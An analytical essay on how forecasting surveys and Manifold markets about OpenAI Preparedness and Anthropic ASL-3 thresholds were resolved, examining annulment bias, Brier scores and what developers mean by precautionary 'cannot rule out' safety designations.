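On May 8, 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the questions on CBRN and persuasion would both resolve "AMBIGUOUS". OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, and it now tracked biological and chemical capabilities under a new category with an updated threshold, so the organisers concluded that they wouldn't be able to resolve either question.

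Epoch AI's table of final results has N/A for persuasion, with the note "Category removed", and a plain "Yes" for CBRN. Epoch AI refers readers to the survey's page for the reasoning behind the resolutions, but a search found no explanation from the organisers for the CBRN reversal. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, writes that he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard because he was in charge of resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, but he doesn't discuss CBRN there.

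Epoch AI's article suggests that the organisers may have judged whether a new model fit the old text. It quotes the 2023 definition of High and says that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". The organisers may instead have accepted OpenAI's High rating in the new biological and chemical category, which the company had by then applied to some models as a precaution. Both approaches lead to YES, but they would settle a disputed case differently. The first requires the resolver to judge what the model can do, while the second relies on OpenAI, as the original question did, but for a rating that was not part of the question.

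Neither approach depends on changes to the framework after May. When the organisers said they could not resolve the question, they already had both the new category and the old definition. The main change was in the evidence about the models. In May, OpenAI's latest models were below High in biology, but by the end of the year the company was treating some as High.

That makes the reversal harder to defend than the YES. If OpenAI's biology rating had stayed below High all year, the organisers could have resolved CBRN as NO or kept their promise to annul. If they would have resolved it as NO, they were using the new category consistently and had only changed their minds about whether it was close enough to the old one. If they would have annulled it, the question could never have resolved NO. They could have avoided this doubt by announcing in May that they would use the new category whatever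 the result.

### Literal NO, annulment or the new category

When a developer drops or redefines a risk category, a resolver can apply the question's text literally, annul the question, or map the old category to a new one. The organisers annulled the persuasion question and seem to have used some form of mapping for the CBRN question. Each approach has a reasonable case, but that case differs between the two questions.

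The questions can be resolved as a literal NO, because they were about whether OpenAI would report a pre-mitigation score of High on CBRN or persuasion before the end of 2025, and it did not. Respondents knew that OpenAI controlled its own scorecard, and some lowered their forecasts because they expected it to under-report. Someone who also allowed for a rewrite of the framework made a good prediction, and annulling the questions would give them no credit.

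Most readers of a results table will take a NO to mean that OpenAI tested for the danger and rated it below High. That would be misleading for persuasion, because OpenAI had stopped rating it. It would be even more misleading for CBRN, because OpenAI kept testing for biological and chemical dangers and began treating models as High.

The organisers wrote four questions about a scorecard on the assumption that OpenAI would keep using it. Once that assumption failed, the forecasts were arguably about something that no longer existed. The organisers used the word "Ambiguous", but under Metaculus' definitions this would be "Annulled", because there was no doubt that OpenAI had dropped persuasion.

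Annulling questions skews a set like this one toward YES, because a YES can come early and a NO has to wait for the deadline. Cybersecurity and autonomy reached their levels before April, so they counted. A category that was heading for a NO when OpenAI rewrote the framework would drop out of the scoring. Under the organisers' May plan, both of the questions left to score were YES, and in the final results all three were. A respondent who had answered 99% to every question would have had a nearly perfect record.

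**Mapping.** The case for mapping the old category to the new one is much stronger for CBRN than for persuasion. OpenAI's new category leaves out nuclear and radiological threats, but a question can still resolve YES, because the old High covered help with any CBRN threat, and a model that gives novices enough help with biological weapons alone would qualify. The omission is a problem only for resolving NO, because a model could be below High on biology and chemistry while giving dangerous help with a radiological weapon, and OpenAI would no longer rate that risk.

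OpenAI can rate a model High as a precaution, without concluding that the model has the ability. A resolver who counts such a rating therefore accepts a weaker claim as well as a different category, and the weaker claim is the bigger problem with the mapping.

Persuasion had no new category for a resolver to use. OpenAI now handles the risk through its rules for models and users and through investigations of misuse, none of which produces a risk level. A resolver could go back to the old definition of High, as Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* does. That market's options describe abilities, including producing content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and it covers models that are never released. Its question therefore still makes sense after OpenAI drops the category. But someone has to decide whether a model is that persuasive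 without a rating from OpenAI, and the survey question left that judgement to OpenAI.

Annulment was the right choice for persuasion. For CBRN, YES is probably closest to what respondents were trying to predict, although the literal text supports it least. YES would have been a good resolution if the organisers had committed to the mapping before they knew which answer it would give.

### What the choice does to the scores

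The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. These are the possible scores for the median forecasts on the two disputed questions.

| Question | Median | If NO | If YES | If annulled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | 30% | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 | No score |
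| Persuasion | 40% | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0.6² = 0.36 | No score |

On CBRN, the median forecast looks good under a literal NO and bad under the mapping. The choice can also reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Someone who said 10% scores 0.01 if the answer is NO and 0.81 if it is YES, while someone who said 65% scores about 0.42 and 0.12.

The effect is still large when averaged over the whole set. The median's score is 0.16 on cybersecurity and about 0.12 on autonomy, whatever happens to the other questions.

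| Resolution of CBRN and persuasion | Questions scored | Median's average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Both NO | 4 | 0.13 |
| Both annulled, as planned in May 2025 | 2 | 0.14 |
| CBRN YES, persuasion NO | 4 | 0.23 |
| CBRN YES, persuasion annulled, as in the final results | 3 | 0.26 |

The median forecast scored 0.14 under the May plan, comfortably better than a constant 50%, but 0.26 under the final resolutions, slightly worse than a constant 50%. The difference comes entirely from the resolver's decision on one of the four questions. Four questions are far too few to judge a group of forecasters.

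The organisers' leaderboard did not use plain Brier scores, so the exact effect on the rankings would be different. According to Epoch AI, leaderboard scores ran from around −6 to 2, with higher being better. Some of Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project were ranked, including Jonas Vollmer in 10th place and Thomas Larsen in 16th. There is no sign that this influenced the decision on CBRN. Their presence is still a good reason to publish the explanation for a reversal prominently, since one resolution can change people's rankings.

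The resolution also affects what people learn from the survey. Epoch AI's conclusion that respondents underestimated how much models could help non-experts depends on how CBRN resolved. (It thinks that many of them were right to doubt that models could develop truly novel threats.)

Epoch AI's diagnosis is useful only if the CBRN question resolves YES. If the organisers had kept the question annulled, Epoch AI would have had no result to explain, and if they had read the question literally and resolved it NO, the same forecasts would have looked sensible. AI Futures Project's own short summary of the 2025 results covers benchmarks, revenue and public concern about AI, but not CBRN. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she "did fine" on the Preparedness questions. She was using the organisers' final resolutions, so her assessment also depends partly on their choice.

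### The same questions on Metaculus

The four questions also ran on Metaculus, in the survey's community. Metaculus lists the cybersecurity question, which had eight forecasters, and the autonomy question, which had six, as resolved YES. The other two were scheduled to resolve on January 1, 2026, but were still unresolved in July. The forecast on the persuasion question, from eight people, was 40% in early 2025.

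The survey's answer to the CBRN question is YES, but the matching question had no answer. Romeo Dean, who apparently moderates the community, could have resolved it himself, but perhaps nobody got round to it. With so few forecasters, there was probably little pressure to decide.

The CBRN forecast on Metaculus rose from 27% in early 2025, based on six forecasters, to 40% by July, based on nine. It rose even though the organisers had said two months earlier that they would annul the survey's version of the question.

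Metaculus doesn't score annulled questions, so forecasters should answer as though the question will resolve YES or NO. Expecting an annulment was therefore no reason to lower their probability. But the figure was based on so few forecasts that one or two people could have moved it, so the rise is weak evidence of what forecasters expected.

Harvard's AI Safety Student Team ran its own copies of the questions, which closed in February 2025. Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* lists 90% for cybersecurity and 65% for CBRN, each from ten forecasters. The persuasion question closed at 41% and was still "waiting to be resolved" that July, according to Metaculus. The group will look far better than the survey's respondents if the CBRN question eventually resolves YES, and far worse if it resolves NO.

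Anyone who uses resolved Metaculus questions to study how well people forecast AI risk will face the same bias that annulment creates, even though Metaculus hasn't annulled any of these questions. The data will include the cybersecurity and autonomy questions, which both resolved YES, but not the CBRN and persuasion questions until someone resolves them.

At least one question for 2026 has a rule for this situation. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026* copies a question from AI Digest's next survey and is about a test of AI research ability whose scores OpenAI reports. If OpenAI changes the tasks, the market uses the latest official version. If no results appear in 2026, it resolves as ambiguous. Under a similar rule, the 2025 survey would have used the new biology category for CBRN and left persuasion without an answer. The organisers reached the same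 two results anyway, but respondents would have known the rule before they forecast.

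## What does a developer claim when it applies safeguards as a precaution?

The YES on the survey's CBRN question may have depended on ratings that OpenAI gave as a precaution. A developer that makes a precautionary designation claims only that its evidence doesn't place the model safely below a capability threshold, and that it will use the stronger safeguards in the meantime.

Frameworks can call for precautionary safeguards because they put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that its policy required a higher safeguard standard for models that reach a threshold, and also for models it had "not yet determined" to be sufficiently far below one. The developer can therefore keep the ordinary safeguards only if it can rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The higher standard applies both when the developer determines that the model has crossed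 it and when the developer can't tell.

A forecasting question usually resolves YES or NO, so someone has to decide which answer applies when a developer adds safeguards without finding that its model has crossed the threshold. Suppose a forecaster sees a 50% chance that a developer will rule out a crossing for its next model, a 40% chance that it will add safeguards without a finding, and a 10% chance that it will announce a crossing. The probability of YES is 10% if the question requires a finding and 50% if safeguards are enough. Two people who agree about the model and the company can therefore be 40 points apart because they read the question differently. Roughly this kind of disagreement divided the Manifold traders over Claude Opus 4.

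| Model | Date | What the developer claimed | Main safeguards | Did a later document settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks" | Filters against help with biological weapons, monitoring, tighter security for the model | No |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 17, 2025 | No "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices, but treated as High in biology | Two-stage monitoring of all conversations, account bans | No |
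| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | "we cannot be certain that it actually has these capabilities", but treated as High in cybersecurity | Training to refuse harmful requests, monitoring, identity checks for some users | Not clearly |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | August 7, 2026 | "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | Isolated testing, monitoring, a pause on internal work without the new controls | Yes, on September 1, 2026 |
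| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 2025 | Past the alert threshold for a cybersecurity CCL, but below the CCL | Faster work on mitigations | Nothing to settle |

Google DeepMind's framework uses early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level (CCL). When Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for cybersecurity, the company reported that the model was still below the CCL but warned that a later version might not be. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, left the status of their current models open. A resolver who treats an early warning as equivalent to "cannot rule out" therefore gives it too much weight.

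### Claude Opus 4 and the answer that never came

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company ruled out a need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4 and released it under ASL-2. For Opus 4, Anthropic ruled out a need for ASL-4 but not ASL-3. Several outside testers had reported that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before, and it did better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring a virus. Anthropic also counted the highest scores that any version of the model had achieved during training, which made it harder to rule out a need for stronger safeguards.

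But Anthropic had partly made the decision before it saw these results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company decided to give its next most advanced model the stronger protections even if it hadn't yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the protections in place before it needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. Anthropic also notes that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

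If Anthropic was going to turn on the ASL-3 safeguards anyway, a forecaster learns little about Opus 4 from their activation. The test results are better evidence, as is Anthropic's separate statement that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The safeguards didn't match the threshold exactly either. CBRN-3 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic at first aimed its new filters only at biological ones. So readers can't reliably tell from "Anthropic has activated ASL-3 protections" which of the four dangers worried the company.

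Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might return the model to ASL-2 if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It doesn't appear to have published a final determination. When it corrected the system card in July and September 2025, it didn't change the statement that the matter was open, and in late November 2026 its announcement still contained the promise to keep evaluating.

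Later system cards covered the next threshold. In August 2025, Anthropic ran tests on Claude Opus 4.1 meant to rule out ASL-4, along with some additional automated tests for ASL-3. That November, it found that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross CBRN-4, but warned that ruling out that threshold with confidence was becoming harder. Anthropic then rewrote its framework, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it evaluated under the new version. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of that model's system card, Anthropic now puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk.

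Anthropic understandably left open whether Opus 4 had crossed CBRN-3. Once it had stronger models that needed the same protections, finding out whether Opus 4 had needed them would have taken specialists' time without changing how the company ran its models. Any open forecasting question on this still needs a document from Anthropic to resolve it, and the company has little reason to write one.

### ChatGPT agent and a threshold crossed in small steps

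ChatGPT agent is a version of OpenAI's chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives an unusual reason for treating it as High in biology: earlier models were already on the cusp of High, and each new one was only slightly better than the last. OpenAI argued that these small steps could together take a model across the threshold. A developer that only asks whether each model is much more dangerous than its predecessor could keep answering no indefinitely.

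The test results were largely inconclusive. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, the agent did no better than earlier models, but every model beat the average human score of 40%. That included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low for CBRN risk, so beating the human average on this test wasn't enough for a High rating. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, the agent did better than OpenAI's other models but scored below the 42% median for 19 PhD scientists.

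OpenAI also had seven experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the agent that would not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, but that inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgement. Some of the agent's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so the experts' clearest evidence of danger concerned a different group. They added that the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, and a few hours of expert testing can't show how far such a person would get.

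OpenAI has since applied the designation to later models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published almost eight months after the agent's release, states that OpenAI is "continuing to treat" the new model as High in biology. A more capable successor can hardly get a lower rating than a model that OpenAI already treats as High, so the label can last for years without anybody answering the original question. Epoch AI made a judgement that OpenAI had avoided when it wrote that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of High.

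### GPT-5.3-Codex and tests that could only rule out

OpenAI explained its reasoning in more detail for cybersecurity. Under its framework, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

OpenAI reports in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the severely harmful past attacks it examined had each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI matched a benchmark to each skill and set a pass mark, which it calls a canary threshold.

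OpenAI considers passing all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. It can rule out High if a model fails one, but it can't confirm High if the model passes all three, because the tests leave out things such as defenders who notice the attack and respond. If a forecasting question requires OpenAI to determine that a model has High capability, perfect scores on these tests would therefore not be enough for the question to resolve YES.

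The previous model in the series, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short on consistency, so OpenAI reported that it did not reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests, but the improvement was uneven. It was no better at professional hacking puzzles, and its score on finding flaws in web applications rose only from 87% to 90%. The large gain was on simulated network attacks, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. (A model solves a scenario if at least one of its 16 attempts works.)

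Outside evidence pointed toward a smaller change. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it was broadly similar to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex and didn't complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios from start to finish. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes High as "a conservative deployment posture", which seems about right for this case. OpenAI was reporting how it would deploy the model, and people who read "High" as a measurement would have overestimated what the tests had shown.

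OpenAI's own language later became less careful. In August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold", which sounds like a finding. Less than a month later, OpenAI again described its February release as the first model it had "treated as" High. Press coverage had dropped the distinction sooner. When GPT-5.3-Codex launched, SecurityBrief Asia reported that OpenAI "classifies" it as High, although the article later mentioned the lack of definitive evidence. A resolver who relies on headlines or on a developer's later summaries could easily record a finding that the developer never made.

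### GPT-6 Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Astra is the clearest case in which a developer made a precautionary designation and later determined whether it was warranted. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

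OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026 that it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated, "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". By the release two days later, OpenAI had also dropped "we believe", and its *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as the company's first model to "reach" Critical.

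OpenAI used the 25 days between the first statement and the finding to collect better evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had been in Astra's training data. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

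OpenAI settled this in under a month, while neither company has settled its first biology designation in more than a year. This is largely because a cyberattack can be demonstrated harmlessly. If a model breaks into a test computer, it has shown the ability. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so developers use quizzes, harmless substitute tasks and expert opinion, which leave much more room for doubt.

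The Astra finding still required some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and OpenAI's published examples concern browser software and one operating system. But the finding is a determination, so a resolver no longer has to guess what the company concluded.

The wording of a question with a deadline matters a great deal. "Will OpenAI report that a model has reached Critical by August 31, 2026?" should resolve NO, because OpenAI had said only, on August 7, that it couldn't rule this out. With a deadline one day later, the same question resolves YES, because the finding came on September 1. Fortune (2026) reported that day that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) could have confused a resolver, because it called the August 7 statement a "designation".

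A question about safeguards would have resolved earlier. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused some internal work on Astra as soon as it could not rule out Critical, more than three weeks before the finding.

### Why developers don't wait for an answer

Developers would often have to delay a release to establish firmly whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic argues that dangerous capabilities are inherently hard to evaluate, and that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. A model far below the threshold fails most of the tests, and there would probably be little dispute about one far above it. Models in between are the hardest to judge, and forecasters most want to know about them.

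Weak test results can't fully rule out a dangerous capability either. OpenAI treats its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting, additional training or more time could bring out abilities the testers missed.

The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, L the expected loss if it has and the developer doesn't add safeguards, and C the cost of adding them. If the safeguards would prevent the whole loss, the developer should add them when pL > C, or p > C/L. If L is 100 times C, it should add them at any probability above 1%. This calculation is very simplified, but it shows why "we cannot rule it out" is hard to turn into a forecast. A developer could reasonably say that whether it thought the probability was 5% or 90%, and none of these announcements included a probability.

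Precautionary designations are still informative. Safeguards inconvenience paying customers, and OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work. Developers also still rule thresholds out when they can. Anthropic did so for Sonnet 4, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in self-improvement. A precautionary designation therefore suggests that a model is closer to the threshold than one its developer has cleared, but it doesn't show how close.

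### The complaint about missing findings

The practice confused some readers from the beginning. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quoted Anthropic's phrase "precautionary and provisional action" and asked how the company distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one it treats as if it had. The commenter also wondered whether this meant Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. That is a fair question, because a developer's obligations can depend on whether it has found that a model reached a threshold, and the developer decides when to make that finding.

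The more serious complaint is that a "provisional" designation has no time limit. Anthropic's announcement set no date for a final answer on Opus 4, and OpenAI has carried its biology designation forward through several models. Each new release makes the question about the earlier model less urgent for the company. Outsiders never learn whether the first model treated as dangerous was in fact dangerous, so they can't check whether the developer's tests gave a useful warning or a false alarm.

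Forcing developers to say YES or NO to whether a model has crossed a threshold would probably make things worse. In May 2025, Anthropic would have had to declare a danger it hadn't established or clear a model it had doubts about, and a company under commercial pressure might well clear the model. It would be better for developers to keep the option of applying safeguards as a precaution, and to publish the probability they assign to the model having crossed the threshold and the evidence that would change their minds. An estimate of 30% for Opus 4, for example, would have been more informative to forecasters than the ASL-3 label, without requiring Anthropic to claim certainty it lacked.

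## Why did markets on the same ASL-3 announcement resolve differently?

Four Manifold markets on ASL-3 were open when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without deciding whether the model needed them. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement to May 22, 2025. Mowshowitz resolved his market YES the next day. A user called cash proposed resolving a second market YES but held off after an objection. A user called Hedgehog, who ran the other two, decided that the announcement wasn't enough to resolve one but was enough to start a six-month countdown in the other.

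| Market | What had to happen | Creator's decision in May 2025 | Later outcome | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz: a "dangerously ASL-3" model by the end of 2025 | Somebody releases a model that fits the 2023 definition, in his judgement | YES on May 23 | None needed | 60 traders, about Ṁ18,000 traded |
| cash: Anthropic announces an ASL-3 system by the end of 2025 | Anthropic says so "without hedging" | Proposed YES, then waited | No record found | 36 traders, Ṁ1,845 traded |
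| Hedgehog: misuse or autonomy as the first route to ASL-3 | Anthropic discloses that a model qualifies | "Not yet" | Plan on November 24 to resolve on Claude Opus 4.5 | Top trader made Ṁ219 |
| Hedgehog: date of the first ASL-3 system | A credible institution discloses that a system qualifies | Started a six-month countdown | "Other" on November 24 | 12 traders, Ṁ5,306 traded |

These markets were so small that one trader's purchase of Ṁ2,750 (mana, Manifold's play money) in Mowshowitz's market exceeded the total traded in cash's market.

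### Mowshowitz: YES within a day

Mowshowitz took his definition of ASL-3 from the post in which Anthropic introduced its first framework. Anthropic called that passage "a very abbreviated summary", and the full policy had more detailed conditions. He had already asked the same question about 2024 in the Manifold market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3*, which attracted 74 traders and resolved NO on January 1, 2025. A commenter on that market quoted Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, who had guessed "maybe 50% odds" of ASL-3 within six to nine months.

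Before the Opus 4 announcement, Manifold showed the 2025 market at 53%, with 49 traders. Afterwards, the trader with the Ṁ2,750 purchase asked Mowshowitz to resolve YES. Nobody made more than Ṁ728 on the market, so if this trader held the shares until resolution, the shares cost at least 79% of their final value (2,750 ÷ 3,478). That is well above the earlier 53%, so the trader probably bought most of them after the news, as a bet on how Mowshowitz would rule. The trader who objected that safeguards are not capabilities had only Ṁ50 on NO.

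Mowshowitz probably wrote the reply telling Eric Neyman that having to deploy the precautions makes a model ASL-3. The reply follows a comment that asked Mowshowitz for his view of the objection.

The ruling doesn't fit well with an earlier answer on Manifold. A trader called Mira had asked whether Mowshowitz would wait for Anthropic to judge a model released at the end of the year, and the answer was yes, "if the answer isn't obvious". In May, Anthropic had not made its judgement and the market still had seven months to run. The objection shows that the answer wasn't obvious to everyone. Mowshowitz could also have resolved to a percentage, which his criteria allowed for genuine uncertainty, though he had set a high bar for that.

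Mowshowitz had some better grounds for YES than the one in the reply. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that Opus 4 was more effective in internal tests than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested that someone "might" be able to make something like COVID with Opus 4's help. This is evidence about the model itself, and Mowshowitz didn't need a formal finding because he had promised only his best judgement.

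A model could also meet the definition by showing "low-level autonomous capabilities". Mowshowitz had interpreted this as anything that would tempt reasonable people to give a model real tasks with real stakes because it made economic sense. By May 2025, many programmers were using AI models in roughly this way. On that reading, the market could have resolved YES without any ruling on weapons. But he had promised to defer to Anthropic on what autonomy meant, and the full 2023 policy already had a much stricter test, so this argument isn't conclusive either.

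### cash: a statement "without hedging"

The Manifold market run by the user cash, *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3*, quoted the same summary of ASL-3 but required Anthropic or its leadership to assert "clearly, credibly, and without hedging" that one of its systems had reached the level. The market would resolve NO if this didn't happen by the end of 2025.

After the release, the creator quoted Anthropic's statement that it had activated the ASL-3 standards, and planned to resolve YES the next morning unless someone objected. The user theincredibleholk pointed out that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that Opus 4 was ASL-3. The creator agreed that this was significant hedging and decided to wait for Anthropic's final determination.

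The market's text covered this case from the start, but its author nearly missed it. The market required an unhedged statement, and without that one comment it would probably have resolved YES on a hedged one.

The traders don't seem to have paid much attention to the wording either. Before the announcement, Manifold showed cash's market at 72%, from 27 traders, and Mowshowitz's at 53%, though the two prices may come from different days. The price of cash's market should have been lower, because its conditions were stricter. Mowshowitz's market could resolve YES on a model from any developer, without an announcement. Almost anything that satisfied cash's criteria would also have satisfied Mowshowitz's, except an ASL-3 model that Anthropic announced but didn't release to outsiders.

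YES was priced at 89% after the creator had decided to wait, so a NO share cost about Ṁ0.11 and would pay Ṁ1 if Anthropic made no clear statement in the rest of the year. In hindsight, NO looks like a good bet, because no final determination on Opus 4 seems to have followed. The traders who bought YES at 89% may have expected a quick determination, or expected the creator to relent.

A search found no record of the final resolution. Manifold lists the question as "managed and resolved by Manifold", so staff may have resolved it, although the creator was clearly in charge in May. Under the market's text, NO was the right answer unless Anthropic made an unhedged statement about a later model.

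### Hedgehog: "not yet" in one market, provisionally yes in another

In one of Hedgehog's markets on Manifold, traders bet on whether a model would first qualify for ASL-3 through misuse or through autonomy, the two conditions in the 2023 policy. After noticing early in May 2025, about three weeks before the announcement, that Anthropic had restructured the policy, Hedgehog translated the old conditions into the new terms. For misuse to win, Anthropic had to claim that a model had passed its CBRN threshold before any model passed its AI R&D threshold or its software engineering checkpoint. The checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of programming tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours.

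This was a sensible translation, because the 2023 autonomy tests had also used tasks of roughly two to eight hours. Anthropic described the checkpoint in version 2.2 as an earlier, less capable stage than the AI R&D thresholds, so a model would normally pass it before them. In practice, the market therefore depended on whether the checkpoint or CBRN-3 would be reached first.

A trader asked whether the Opus 4 announcement was enough to resolve the market. Hedgehog called the case "a bit dicey" but answered "not yet", and quoted Anthropic's statement that it had made no determination.

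On November 24, 2025, Hedgehog announced a plan to resolve the market on Claude Opus 4.5 and gave traders 24 hours to object. The CBRN section of that model's system card contained the sentence "As a result, we determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate". Hedgehog thought the system cards were "fairly confusing" about which models had qualified, but found this sentence much clearer than anything on earlier models, and saw nothing as clear on autonomy or software engineering. The card supports that last point, since a blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), quotes Anthropic's determination that the model did not cross AI R&D-4. The market page ranks traders by profit, which suggests that the market resolved, but a search found no record of the answer.

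The sentence about Opus 4.5 is less decisive than it looks, because version 2.2 made ASL-3 safeguards appropriate even when Anthropic merely couldn't rule out that a model needed them.

The case for Hedgehog's plan is stronger under the 2023 policy, which the market cited. In that policy, Anthropic used "ASL-3" loosely for models whose capabilities merited the measures. Saying that the measures are appropriate comes close to saying that a model's capabilities merit them, which Anthropic's statement in May did not do.

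Hedgehog's other market, Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, accepted a disclosure from any credible research institution, as long as the disclosure explicitly mentioned the ASL framework. Hedgehog promised not to "directly litigate what counts", and would run a one-week poll if traders disagreed about an institution's credibility. The market would stay open for six months after the first qualifying disclosure, in case an older model turned out to have reached ASL-3 first.

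Hedgehog counted the six months from Anthropic's announcement. The announcement would no longer count if Anthropic decided within that time that Opus 4 was only ASL-2. Anthropic made no such decision, and the market resolved to "Other" on November 24, the same day Hedgehog proposed using Opus 4.5 for the misuse market. Hedgehog had therefore accepted Opus 4 as the first ASL-3 system in one market after finding the same announcement insufficient in another.

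The status of Opus 4 made almost no difference to the second market, which explains the apparent inconsistency. Traders were betting on the quarter in which the first ASL-3 model finished training. The listed answers ran from the last quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2025, and "Other" covered everything else. Hedgehog evidently assumed that Opus 4 finished training after March 2025, which put it under "Other", along with any later model. If Anthropic had decided that Opus 4 was not an ASL-3 model, the market would probably have reached the same answer a few months later. Only the discovery that an older model was ASL-3 could have changed the answer, and the waiting period left time for that.

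A wrong YES in the misuse market would have been harder to correct, because that market had no waiting period. Hedgehog had a third market with a similar problem, Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system that they claim qualifies*. It required Anthropic itself to have trained a model and "found it to qualify", and the company had avoided making that finding in May.

### Why the creators disagreed

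Traders and creators were mostly looking at the same evidence. Anthropic's statement that it had not made a determination appeared in the comments on three of the markets, and Hedgehog took it into account without prompting in the fourth. The statement did not persuade Mowshowitz, but it stopped the user cash from going ahead. The markets must therefore have resolved differently mainly because of their rules and how their creators applied them.

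None of the markets named safeguards in its criteria. Mowshowitz's definition described a capability, cash's market required an announcement, and Hedgehog's markets required a disclosure that a system qualified. Each creator therefore had to judge whether the new safeguards were evidence that the criteria had been met. The safeguards are some evidence of a dangerous capability, but almost no evidence that the company made an unhedged announcement, which anyone can check by reading what it wrote.

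Mowshowitz also had far more discretion, so he could hear the objection and overrule it without breaking his rules. cash had no such freedom under the market's text, and could hardly ignore the hedge once somebody had pointed it out. Hedgehog tried to give up discretion by refusing to litigate what counts, but still had to decide whether a precautionary announcement was a disclosure. Hedgehog decided this without the promised poll, which was only for disputes about credibility.

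All four markets relied on the 2023 definition although version 2.2 was in force, so the old definition can't explain by itself why they resolved differently. It did make all of them harder to resolve. Anthropic's policy now used "ASL" for safeguards, so the company had little reason to write that a certain system "is ASL-3", which was the statement traders were waiting for. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" when asked about one of its promises.

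The old definition could also mislead a careful trader. Before the announcement, a commenter in cash's market argued that the autonomy criterion "isn't that hard" and that a model would probably meet it by 2025. The commenter quoted the 2023 test, which required a model to succeed once in ten tries on half of the tasks. This was a reasonable forecast of what models could do, but Anthropic no longer required ASL-3 safeguards for that level of autonomy, so a model could have passed the test without giving Anthropic any reason to announce ASL-3. Hedgehog was the only creator who updated the criteria to account for this before the announcement.

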